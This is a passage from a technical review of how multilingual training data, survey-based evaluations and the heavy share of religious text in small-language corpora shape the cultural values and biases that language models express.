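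Rystrøm and colleagues used a regression to relate this correlation to the model's average score on language benchmarks. They allowed the effect to differ by language and model family, and controlled for how consistently a model answered repeated questions on the same topic. Gemma models with higher benchmark scores matched the survey better in all four languages. The results for the OpenAI and OLMo models were inconsistent. An earlier version of the study, which did not include OLMo, found a positive relation for OpenAI's models in English, none in Danish and a negative one in Dutch.

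The researchers suggest that better language skills help a weak model follow instructions and recall facts about a country, but that there may be a threshold beyond which other things matter more. Small Gemma models would fall below this threshold and OpenAI's models above it.

Consistency turned out to be a stronger predictor than language ability in the earlier version. Survey respondents resampled from the same country gave consistency scores between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models scored lower, especially outside English. Noise of this kind limits how high a correlation with the survey can go. The usual formula is:

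observed correlation = true correlation × √(model consistency × survey consistency)

If the model's consistency were 0.3 (an invented figure) and the survey's were 0.75, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.47. The highest survey match in the earlier version was around 0.4. A language with little text may therefore score badly because the model's answers in it are unstable, even if they are right on average.

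Danish and Dutch also allowed a rough test of pretraining against post-training, since each has most of its speakers in one country. Answers should resemble local opinion if text in the language determined them, and American opinion if post-training, which is mostly in English, did. In the earlier version, five of six models were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The amount of text does not easily explain why more models were closer to American values in Dutch than in Danish, since Dutch has about four times as many speakers and more text on the web.

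However, the study does not measure training text. The Gemma models differ in size, and a larger model can get better at Danish without any increase in the Danish share of its training text. The results show that a model can be better at a language without matching its speakers' survey answers more closely, but they don't show what effect more Danish text would have. Factual knowledge can also lag behind fluency. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions collected in 11 language groups. It reports that models with strong multilingual performance can still have weak knowledge of local culture, a pattern consistent with uneven training coverage.

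### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Kazemi's regression on newer models, but several studies have tested related points. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering seven languages and 13 countries.

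Their baseline was each model's answer to the question asked in English with no mention of a country. They measured its distance from the survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1, changed the prompt, and measured the distance again. In one version they only translated the question. In the others they said that the user came from a certain country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer each change brought the answers to the survey responses. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

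| | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The baseline distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the gap by about a fifth. Translating the question barely reduced it, and made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Answers changed by an average of 0.11 to 0.14 with the language, but mostly did not move closer to those of its speakers. Gemini's figures are less reliable because it hedged or declined to answer 14% to 21% of the time.

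Kazemi and colleagues used a form of role play, so their error rates correspond to the third column. Wedgwood and colleagues show that role play can bring answers considerably closer to speakers' values than using the language alone. So a newer model might score well on Kazemi's test and still give a Hindi speaker answers no closer to Indian opinion than its answers in English.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that one model's civic and moral judgments varied meaningfully by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) gives some support to the idea that more text in a language brings answers closer to its speakers' values. Models' answers matched a country's survey responses better when the prompt was in that country's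 language. The correlation reached 0.37, or only about 14% of the variance, for EuroLLM, the European model whose language shares appear above. Qwen's answers matched more uniformly across combinations of language and country. The paper attributes the difference to EuroLLM's European training data, but the correlations changed substantially with the prompt and with the method of choosing each token.

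### What else differs between languages

Languages with more web text tend to have richer speakers. In Kazemi's data, Greek has 13.5 million native speakers and 0.5% of websites, while Hindi has 350 million and 0.04%, so Greek has over 300 times as many websites per native speaker. A regression on web presence therefore partly reflects wealth, which is related to what people believe about religion, family and authority. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for GDP per capita.

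Wealth also matters within countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, averaged over their models, surveys and languages, the models' answers matched respondents' answers more closely as respondents' education and social class rose. A country may therefore appear better represented only because its survey sample includes more university graduates. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses 53 value questions from the European Social Survey, addresses this problem with inverse propensity weighting. It weights respondents so that the samples from different countries resemble each other in characteristics such as education, and then compares the countries.

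The distance between a country's survey answers and Western ones could produce Kazemi's correlation even if local text had no effect. Suppose a model has absorbed one set of Western opinions and answers 6 to some question in every language. The relative difference is 14% in a country where the average is 7, 50% where it is 4, and 100% where it is 3. If the countries with low averages happen to have few websites, error rates will rise as web presence falls. A simple check would be to use the American survey averages as the answers for all 21 countries and measure how much of the variance in the resulting errors web presence explains. If the result came close to 44%, the regression would be weak evidence that training text matters.

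Poor comprehension has a similar effect. A model that does not understand a question may pick an option at random, and random choices on a scale from 1 to 10 average 5.5, which is far from the views of any population with strong opinions. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five open models for advice on everyday matters such as health and business. Another model judged the replies, and those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Replies originally written in English still scored higher than Hindi ones after the researchers translated each set into the other language. Jain and Chopra suspect that the amount of pretraining text is responsible, but did not test this.

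Asking in the local language can also shrink differences that appear in a model's answers in English. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option without generating text. They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents to it in English and Arabic. Its answers for Saudis and Americans differed in the expected direction in both languages, but less in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the questions rather than the language of the descriptions.

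Translation causes errors even when the model understands every word. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains that the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population. The versions differ. Native speakers who checked them for Kazemi found that the English statement about children suffering "when a mother works for pay" refers in Vietnamese to a mother who spends too much time working. In Hausa, a question about crime uses a word for terrorism.

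Kazemi's team kept these wordings because the respondents had answered them. This makes it fair to compare the model with people but not to compare countries, since Vietnamese and English speakers answered different questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write the questions, and they corrected machine translations by hand. The model and the respondents in their study may therefore have answered slightly different questions.

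Developers also put more post-training effort into some languages than others. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that extra fine-tuning may explain GPT-4o's unusual results in English, German and Japanese. Jain and Chopra's tests included two models that different companies had fine-tuned from the same original. Sarvam-m, which targets Indian users, did better in English and Hindi, and Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. These scores measure the quality of the models' advice, not its values, but they show that models with the same pretraining can end up with different strengths in different languages.

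*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models' answers to prompts in English and in the user's native language, with the user's country named in both. Writing in the native language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, by almost the same amount, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. A language's web presence cannot explain these differences, because the number of websites in a language is the same for every developer. The developers' data mixtures and post-training may both differ, and the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

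### Separating the explanations

Adding all these variables to Kazemi's regression would make the estimates very imprecise, because there are 21 countries and five or six predictors that rise and fall together. If the other predictors jointly explained 80% of the variation in web presence, for example, the standard error of its coefficient would be √(1/(1 − 0.8)) ≈ 2.2 times as large as if they were unrelated to it.

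A better design would test many models in each language and use the differences between models:

error(c, m) = country effect(c) + model effect(m) + β × log tokens(l, m) + γ × post-training(l, m) + noise

Here c is the country, l its language and m the model. The country effect accounts for everything that stays the same across models, including wealth, the distance from Western opinion and the wording of the questionnaire. The model effect accounts for each model's general quality. The coefficient β then shows whether a model has fewer errors for a country when it has more text in that country's language than its other languages would suggest. If β is negative, more text goes with a better match. Each country appears once for each model, so the rows are not independent and the analysis must allow for correlated errors within a country.

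Studies of this question have to compare models by the number of training tokens in a language, because the number of websites in that language is the same for all models. Takase and Honda's method estimates token counts for open models, and these vary enough to be useful. For instance, Sarashina 2.2 was trained on more than eight times as many Japanese tokens as Llama 3.1. The error measure should give the same result if the answer scale is reversed, and each question should be asked both with and without the country's name, so that knowledge of a population is not mistaken for expressed values.

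Comprehension is partly a result of the training text. If more Swahili text improves the answers by helping the model understand Swahili, a regression that controls for comprehension will remove that improvement from β. This brings β closer to the effect of the opinions in the text, provided that nothing else influences both comprehension and survey match. Researchers would also need to report β without the control, which estimates the total effect of the text.

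Another check is to compare countries that share a language. Wedgwood's study includes Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish. Within one model, the amount of Spanish text is the same for all three Spanish-speaking countries, so it cannot explain why the model matches one country's values better than another's. If these differences are as large as those between languages, the amount of text is probably not the main reason a model matches some countries better than others.

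A comparison across languages would also need to account for what the text contains, using at least the proportions of news, scripture and translated pages and a measure of press freedom, which Waight and colleagues relate to models' answers in 37 countries. Post-training would be the hardest variable to account for, because companies rarely disclose it and those that collect the most Japanese text are also likely to spend the most on Japanese example answers and preference judgments. Researchers can separate the effects of text and post-training by training the models themselves and changing only the mixture of languages.

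## Models trained from scratch on different language mixtures

Researchers who train models from scratch can change the language mixture while keeping the size, architecture and number of training tokens the same, and can test the models before any post-training. If two of these models answer differently in Italian, the mixture is the likely cause, unless the difference is due to chance. Continued pretraining, which Waight and colleagues used with Chinese news, takes less compute, but it starts from a model already trained on a mixture someone else chose.

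When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding text in one language means removing text in another, so the second language's share of the data and its amount of text both fall. Researchers can keep that amount constant by adding the new text without removing any, but then the model trains for longer. They need both kinds of run to tell whether share or amount matters.

### One language or five

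Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, trained six models with about 2.7 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens each. They trained five on one language each (English, French, German, Italian or Spanish) and the sixth on a 20% sample of each of those five corpora, so the kind of text in each language was about the same as in the single-language models. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, and the rest came from smaller collections that varied by language, such as debates of the German parliament.

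The researchers tested the models for stereotypes rather than for moral or political positions. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 sentence pairs like the earlier one about women and men as drivers. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, minus 50, so a model with no overall preference scores 0.

The other test, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about short passages. In one passage, a white man and a Black woman have a minor car accident and start shouting at each other in the road, and the question is which of them stayed in the car. The passage gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other passages do contain the answer.

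The multilingual model did better than the single-language models in all five languages. Its CrowS-Pairs scores were closer to 0, and it answered more BBQ questions correctly. The gain on BBQ came entirely from the passages without an answer, where it chose "I don't know" more often. Its accuracy fell on passages that did contain the answer. Nie and colleagues suggest that the mixture of languages made the model more cautious.

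The researchers machine-translated both tests from English. Fluent speakers who checked a sample of the CrowS-Pairs translations found most correct. But the Spanish checker saw no bias in 16 of 58 sentences, and an earlier audit had found 97% of the original pairs unusable. Tests built on translated American stereotypes may also miss prejudices common in Italian or German text.

### Low bias or low ability

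The models did poorly at reading comprehension. The table shows their percentage accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, so guessing would give 25%.

| | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language model | 31.7 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Multilingual model | 27.0 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 27.2 |

The multilingual model showed less bias, but it was also worse at language understanding, and poor understanding lowers measured bias. A model that cannot distinguish the two sentences in a pair assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability about half the time, which the test scores as no bias.

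Suppose that a model favours the stereotype in 70% of the pairs it can make sense of and in 50% of the rest. If it can make sense of 80% of the pairs, it favours the stereotype in 66% overall and scores 16. If it can make sense of only 40%, it favours the stereotype in 58% overall and scores 8. The measured bias halves even though the model still favours the stereotype in 70% of the pairs it can make sense of.

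BBQ has a similar weakness. Half of its passages lack the answer. Consider a model that ignores the passage, answers "I don't know" in a fraction u of cases and otherwise picks one of the two people at random. Its overall accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ × u + ½ × (1 − u)/2 = (1 + u)/4

If a model that understands nothing raises its share of "I don't know" answers from 30% to 50%, its accuracy rises from 32.5% to 37.5%. A simple shift towards "I don't know" would also produce the pattern that Nie and colleagues found, with better answers where information is missing and worse ones where it is present. They also report that their models scored 20.83% below GPT-3's 55.73% on BBQ. If this means percentage points, the models' accuracy was about 35%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options.

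The experiment cannot separate lower bias from lower ability, but the reduction in bias may still be real. The single-language models answered questions about a passage somewhat better than chance, and CrowS-Pairs is easier, since it only requires a model to have learned which words tend to go together.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of adding four languages from the effect of removing most of the English text. The English model was trained on 52 billion English tokens, and the multilingual model on about 10.4 billion. An English-only model trained on 10.4 billion tokens would have been a useful control. If it showed as little bias as the multilingual model, the four added languages would not have contributed to the reduction.

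### Adding languages without removing text

Levy, John and colleagues (2023) came closer to providing this control in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*. They trained versions of BERT, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. They used the same number of articles in each language, dropping some from the larger Wikipedias and repeating some from the smaller ones. The researchers trained one model per language and two multilingual models. One multilingual model used all the articles, so it was trained on as much Italian text as the Italian model. The other used a smaller sample, the same total size as the training set of a single-language model.

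They then fine-tuned every model to classify text as positive or negative and tested each model on sentences such as "Everyone hates Jewish women", changing only the group. Their bias score is the standard deviation, across groups, of the probability that the model assigns to "positive". If a model treats all groups alike, the score is 0. The table shows the scores for sentences about women, first after single-language pretraining and then after multilingual pretraining.

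| | English | Spanish | Italian | Chinese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.079 → 0.063 | 0.090 → 0.065 | 0.121 → 0.131 | 0.050 → 0.034 | 0.071 → 0.081 |
| Religion | 0.112 → 0.099 | 0.071 → 0.071 | 0.100 → 0.104 | 0.063 → 0.122 | 0.172 → 0.136 |
| Nationality | 0.014 → 0.019 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.023 → 0.049 | 0.035 → 0.024 | 0.064 → 0.084 |

The matching scores for men bring the total to 30 comparisons. Bias fell in 15, rose in 14 and stayed the same in one. Levy and colleagues conclude that multilingual pretraining has no consistent effect on bias.

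Both experiments included English, Spanish and Italian. In Levy's, bias fell in nine of the twelve comparisons for English and Spanish, which mostly agrees with Nie's result, but rose in all six for Italian. One possible reason is that Nie's Italian shared a model with English and three related or neighbouring languages, while Levy's shared one with Chinese and Hebrew. Nie and colleagues also tested the pretrained models directly, whereas Levy and colleagues had to fine-tune theirs first, which may have hidden or added differences. Levy and colleagues averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but this does not remove random variation from pretraining.

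The published bias scores do not distinguish between the two multilingual models, which makes the size-matched control less useful, but the accuracy figures do. The English model classified 94.4% of the sentences about race correctly, compared with 88.5% for the smaller multilingual version and 98.5% for the one trained on all the text. In the other four languages, both multilingual versions classified these sentences less accurately than the single-language model, so adding other languages reduced accuracy even when the amount of text in the original language stayed the same. This may be because the models had limited capacity, with only about 110 million parameters.

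Multilingual fine-tuning had a clearer effect than multilingual pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing multilingual BERT on all five languages instead of one, bias rose in 26 of 30 comparisons. But adding languages also changed the kind of text. The English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew examples were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian examples were tweets and hotel reviews. When the researchers used only the three languages with Amazon reviews, the differences in the model's predictions shrank. Some of the apparent effect of mixing languages probably came from mixing sources.

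Models trained on several languages still had associations specific to each one. In sentences about women, the ready-made multilingual BERT, fine-tuned on all five languages, rated Italians 0.118 more positively than the average nationality in Italian, but 0.013 less positively in English. It rated Chinese women 0.078 above average in Chinese and 0.054 below average in Spanish. In nearly every case, the models also scored a language's majority religion more positively than other religions. These preferences for groups are weak evidence of moral positions, but they are the kind of difference one would expect if text in a language mostly comes from people who belong to its dominant groups.

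### Moral scores and confused words

Hämmerl and colleagues compared moral judgments, which are only loosely related to stereotypes, in XLM-R and five single-language models. They did not pretrain these models themselves, and the amounts of training text differed widely. For Czech, XLM-R was trained on 4.4 gigabytes and the single-language model on 80. For Arabic, the amounts were 5.4 and 24 gigabytes.

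The single-language models did not consistently agree better with human ratings of the same actions than the multilingual model, XLM-R, as they should have if more text made moral scores more reliable. In Czech, the single-language model had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for XLM-R. In Arabic the correlations were almost the same (0.76 and 0.77), and in Chinese XLM-R did better (0.86 compared with 0.80). The ratings came from an online study with no separate data for Czech or Arabic speakers, so a lower correlation in Czech could reflect either a worse model or a real difference in opinion.

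Hämmerl and colleagues searched film subtitles in two languages for pairs of translated sentences with very different scores. Most of the large gaps were errors. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" a score of 0.65, clearly good, and its translation "Pure poison" a score of −0.69, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word for a present. The German single-language model gave the German phrase −0.61. In Czech, XLM-R gave positive scores to sentences containing the word for murderer, possibly because it resembles the Russian word for doctor.

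In any experiment with language mixtures, adding a language can change a model's moral scores in another language simply because two words look alike. A researcher who saw only the averages might mistake this for one culture's norms influencing another culture.

The group also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much weight people place on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. No model reproduced the pattern of answers from any of the countries compared. The scores for different languages were somewhat more alike within XLM-R than between the separate models, which Hämmerl and colleagues regard as weak evidence that languages in a shared model become more similar. The group had to reword many of the questionnaire's statements because the models reacted to individual negative words, which further weakens this evidence.

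### What a second language does to English

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched models, each with about 310 million parameters, to find out whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian, Ukrainian and German, from a collection of text suitable for children.

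This study compared an English-only model with a bilingual one to test the share of English in the training text separately from its amount. In one comparison, both models trained on about 50 million English tokens, and the bilingual model trained on another 50 million in its second language. In the other, both trained on about 100 million tokens in total, so the bilingual model had half as much English. The researchers ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones.

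A model represents a word internally as a long list of numbers, and two models trained separately use unrelated coordinate systems. The researchers therefore rotated one model's coordinates until 3,000 common English words lined up as well as possible with the other's. They then took 1,000 other English terms and measured where each lay along 50 lines, such as the ones from "obedience" to "autonomy" and from "sacred" to "secular". The disagreement between two models along one line is:

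D = average over all terms of | position in model A − position in model B |

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random numbers. The researchers subtracted this disagreement, so a positive result means the second language made a difference beyond chance. The table gives the median excess disagreement across the eight languages.

| | Same English documents | Different English documents |
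|---|---|---|
| Equal English text | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Equal total text | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The excess was positive in all 32 combinations of language and comparison. It was larger when the bilingual model had less English, but it remained when both models had the same amount. Adding a second language therefore seems to have some effect beyond that of reducing the amount of English.

Adding a second language changed the models' answers only slightly compared with the ordinary disagreement between two English-only models. With equal English text, two English-only models disagreed by 2.26 on average, and the second language added a mean of 0.18, or about 8%. With equal total text, the English-only disagreement was 3.20, and the second language added 0.46, or about 14%. The disagreement between English-only models varied from pair to pair, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.30. These baselines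 came from only three independent pairs at each training length, and each bilingual model had only one run. With more runs, the added disagreement could turn out smaller, or vanish for some languages.

The second language seems to shift the positions of the model's English words in general, not just those about values. As a check, Mukherjee and colleagues included 100 everyday physical words, such as names of body parts. These moved by 0.48 on average, more than the 0.39 for terms about values, religion, food and other cultural matters. The researchers did not test whether the models' answers changed, and a shift in the position of "marriage" between "sacred" and "secular" would not necessarily alter what a model writes about divorce.

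### From no English to nothing else

In a larger study, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages and varied the share of English from 0% to 100%.

In one series, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in other languages. In the other, the researchers kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English, for a total of up to 225 billion. In the largest mixture, the non-English share had fallen from 100% to 40%, although the amount of non-English text was the same.

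The researchers measured how well each model predicted new text. In the series with a fixed total amount of text, predictions in the other languages stayed about equally good until English reached roughly 40%, then got worse. In the series with a fixed amount of non-English text, those predictions hardly changed. Scores on multilingual benchmarks did not fall in either series. A model's performance in a language therefore depended on the amount of training text in that language, and the language's share of the mixture mattered little within this range.

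Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the tokens. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the 3-billion-parameter model's average English benchmark score fell from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. This casts some doubt on the idea that the "curse of multilinguality" explains why mT0-XXL matches Egyptian survey answers poorly, since that model is over four times as large. The group attributes the curse to limited model capacity and heavy use of low-quality text in small languages rather than to the number of languages.

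The order in which languages were introduced made little difference by the end of training. Models that began with only English, or with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, reached about the same quality in the remaining languages as models trained on the whole mixture from the start. When training added new languages, performance in the earlier ones got worse for a while and then recovered. It is unknown whether opinions learned early recover in the same way.

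### Measuring values with the same design

Foroutan and colleagues did not measure values, and none of these experiments varied a language's share of the training text and compared the resulting answers with a survey of its speakers. Foroutan and colleagues' design could do this with little change. A researcher would train the same two series of models and ask each model World Values Survey questions in English and, for example, Polish. The researcher would then measure how far the model's Polish answers are from its English answers and from those of Polish respondents as the amount of English training text increases.

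The two series lead to different predictions:

| | Polish text | Polish share | If only the amount matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, more English | falls | falls | answers change | answers change |
| Fixed Polish text, more English | constant | falls | answers stay the same | answers change |

The lower row is more informative because the model loses no Polish text there. If its Polish answers still moved towards the English ones, English norms would be spreading. If they didn't move, that would suggest that a developer can add as much English as it likes, provided that it keeps the Polish.

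Another of the group's experiments could help test which language's norms spread. They trained models on mostly Slavic languages, such as Bulgarian and Ukrainian, with either English or Russian as the dominant language. The models predicted text about equally well with either dominant language when its share was 50% or less, and slightly better with Russian when its share was above 60%. A researcher could give such models survey questions in Bulgarian and see whether the answers are closer to American or Russian opinion. Both models would have the same amount of Bulgarian text, so any consistent difference would come from the dominant language or the kind of text used in that language.

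Models without post-training do not reliably answer questionnaires, so the researcher would have to compare the probabilities of possible answers, as Arora and colleagues did. Each mixture would need several runs with different random starting points, because Mukherjee's results show how much two models can differ by chance. Nie's results show why a comprehension test in the same language is necessary. If the 1.1-billion-parameter model's Polish answers are mostly noise, the experiment would need the 3-billion-parameter model or a larger one. To cover the systems people use, it would also have to give every model identical post-training, which Foroutan and colleagues left out because of the cost.

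### Repetition in small experiments

Researchers who cannot afford a full-sized run usually try out mixtures in short ones and assume that the result will carry over. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this often fails when some of the text is scarce. If a corpus has n tokens and makes up a fraction h of a training run of T tokens, the model passes through it this many times:

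passes = T × h / n

If the mixture stays the same (constant h), a training run twenty times as long repeats the scarce corpus twenty times as often. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that repeated text is as useful as new text for about four passes, and that further passes help less and less.

Researchers combined about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with a much larger web corpus and looked for the mixture that best trained a model to predict new Wikipedia text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a run with a sixteenth of the full number of tokens gave an estimate of the best web share that was off by 85 percentage points. This shorter run had barely begun to repeat the articles, so a mixture made up largely of them looked best. Shrinking the Wikipedia corpus by the same factor as the run kept the number of passes the same and reduced the error to 10 points.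 With biomedical abstracts in place of the Wikipedia articles, the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

Zhou and colleagues found, however, that matching the passes made the single short run less accurate for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. They also found that researchers can skip matching if they run experiments at two or more lengths and extrapolate the trend, though this used 19% to 94% as many tokens as the full run.

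The study mixed different sources of English text and measured how well models predicted text, so applying it to languages and values is an inference, though the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a small language has 0.5 billion tokens of text and makes up 1% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens. The model will see 10 billion tokens of the language, or 20 passes over its text. In a trial run of 50 billion tokens, 1% is 0.5 billion, or a single pass. The trial would show how the model answers after reading the text once, which may be a poor guide to how it answers after reading it 20 times. To get 20 passes in the trial, the researcher would have to cut the language's corpus to 25 million tokens.

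Repetition barely affects Nie's experiment, since all five languages had enough text to fill a training run without it. Because none of the five was short of text, the results may not apply to low-resource languages. Levy and colleagues repeated articles from the smaller Wikipedias, so their models differ in how much text was repeated as well as in language.

Cutting a corpus can also change its mix of sources. Zhou and colleagues kept the first part of each dataset, which is harmless if the documents are in random order. If they aren't, the first twentieth of a small language's corpus might come from a single website. A researcher studying values would need to draw documents at random from every source, so that the smaller corpus keeps the same proportions of news, scripture and encyclopaedia pages.

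## Religious text in small languages

The experiments that measured stereotypes or moral scores used languages with plenty of text from varied sources. For most languages on the web, developers cannot choose such a mix, because much of the available text is scripture or other religious writing. If the kind of training text in a language shapes the values a model expresses in it, the effect should be easiest to see in these languages.

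### How much of the text is religious

Penedo and colleagues used web addresses to trace the sources of FineWeb2's text in small languages. For each language they counted the documents from every website, then averaged the frequencies across languages and labelled the most common sites by hand as Bible sites or Wikipedia-related ones. These sites supplied more than half of the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script combinations, which is the 70% mentioned earlier. Bible sites account for most of this, since Wikipedia contributes only a small fraction in most languages.

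The figure is only a rough guide to how religious the text is. The 39 Bible sites on the list include those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which publish much besides scripture. The list has no Islamic, Hindu or Buddhist sites, so it misses their scriptures. The group also counted documents rather than tokens, so a long chapter of scripture counts the same as a two-line encyclopaedia entry.

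Many of these corpora are also tiny, with 100 documents or fewer for 642 of the combinations. The New Testament has 260 chapters, so if a site puts each chapter on its own page, each of these 642 corpora may hold less than half of it.

Google researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier crawl (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023). Before they finished the *MADLAD-400* corpus, two team members split up 498 languages and inspected 20 documents in each. They did not speak most of the languages, so they searched the web for sentences from unfamiliar ones and looked for clues in the web addresses. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages (28%), Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 and Latter-day Saints text in two, though a language could be counted in more than one of these groups.

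A sample of 20 documents is enough to recognise a corpus that is nearly all scripture, but it gives only a rough idea of proportions. If half of a language's documents were religious, the sample could easily contain from 6 to 14 of them. Notes about religious text were also optional, so the auditors may have missed some languages. FineWeb2's figure of 70% is much higher, partly because the figure includes Wikipedia and the dataset covers many more very small languages.

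Filtering a web crawl can make the resulting corpus more religious than the pages it came from. Penedo and colleagues point out that the language classifier they used was trained to recognise many languages from the Bible, often the only clean text available. Such a classifier probably gives a higher confidence score to a psalm than to a football forum in the same language, and the pipeline discards documents with low scores. For languages without a Wikipedia, the group also set several quality limits using the classifier's training text, so everyday writing that differs from scripture in word length or punctuation could fail those checks too.

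Filters can also remove religious text by accident. Kudugunta and colleagues tested a toxic-word filter on a separate collection of translated sentences. It flagged text from the Quran in languages such as Indonesian, Urdu and Persian because its word lists included words such as "mercy" and "purity". They noticed the problem and judged the filter unusable for most of their purposes. A team that didn't check what the filter flagged would have removed Islamic scripture for reasons unrelated to its quality.

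### Why so much of it is scripture

The Bible is the most translated book in the world, with versions in more than 2,000 languages. According to Hutchinson's *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), language researchers also like it because it is carefully translated, often free to use and available electronically, and divided into numbered verses, which make it easy to match a sentence with its translation. In a sample of 88 research papers that mention the Bible, Hutchinson found that 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language.

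Missionaries produced many of these translations to win converts. Protestant churches in particular hold that people should hear scripture in their own language, whereas some other religions give one language a special status for their sacred texts. This helps explain why the audit of MADLAD-400 reported no language with a significant amount of Quran text, although Islam has nearly two billion followers. Missionary translation also misses some small languages. Hutchinson cites linguists who found that the most endangered languages are the least likely to attract the attention of SIL International, a large Bible translation organisation based in the United States.

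A language can have millions of speakers and still have little text apart from scripture. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024, since updated) found that most datasets for Ghana's languages are either religious or extremely small. The review attributes this to the languages being used mainly in informal settings. Twi, for example, accounts for about 90% of Ghana's television programming in languages other than English, but broadcasts do not produce web pages. Of the 36 studies in the review, nine used Bible translations, two used text from the Jehovah's Witnesses, and another used Seventh-day Adventist study books.

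*Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) warns that religious text may not match the norms of a language's speakers when most of them follow another faith. This is a particular risk with missionary translations, since missionaries have the most reason to translate scripture for people who do not yet share their religion. Some Indigenous communities also associate the Bible with colonial violence, and for this reason *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) left all religious text out of its training data.

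Scripture is weak evidence of what a language's speakers think, even where most of them are Christian. The Bible contains little about many of the World Values Survey's topics, such as science, corruption and political parties. Christians also disagree about divorce and the role of women, but a corpus consisting only of a Bible translation contains none of their arguments. English training text includes the Bible too, but also sermons, criticism and jokes about it.

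Some small languages have other sources of text, but these have their own biases. *NE-BERT* (2026) describes a model for nine languages of Northeast India, trained on public text from government, schools and the media. It lists gender, religious and caste bias among the risks, and warns that training on a very small corpus could amplify any bias it contains.

### One text in hundreds of languages

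The JW300 corpus contains about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages. Agić and Vulić released it in 2019 after collecting the text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Most of it comes from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, which cover many everyday topics as well as religion. The corpus became popular because few other sources offered this much modern prose in so many languages. Hutchinson counted more than 180 citations by March 2024.

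Masakhane, a grassroots group that builds language technology for Africa, trained translation models on JW300, a corpus of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The distributors had taken the corpus down after a copyright complaint by the time Lignos and colleagues wrote in 2022. Masakhane stopped training on it in 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright, and the Jehovah's Witnesses then refused the group's request for permission. Web crawls still collect text from the website, which is on FineWeb2's list of Bible sites.

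Magazines like these may affect a model's answers more than scripture does. An article about marriage or blood transfusions states a position in modern language, similar to that of a survey question or a request for advice. If a model learned a small language mainly from JW300, its training text in that language would contain one denomination's views on many subjects and few replies from anyone else.

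The Bible and JW300 have nearly the same content in every language, so they are unlikely to explain why a model answers differently in two small languages that both depend on them. They could more plausibly make answers in small languages resemble one another and differ from those in English or Russian, which have a wide range of sources. This prediction is hard to test with studies of large languages alone.

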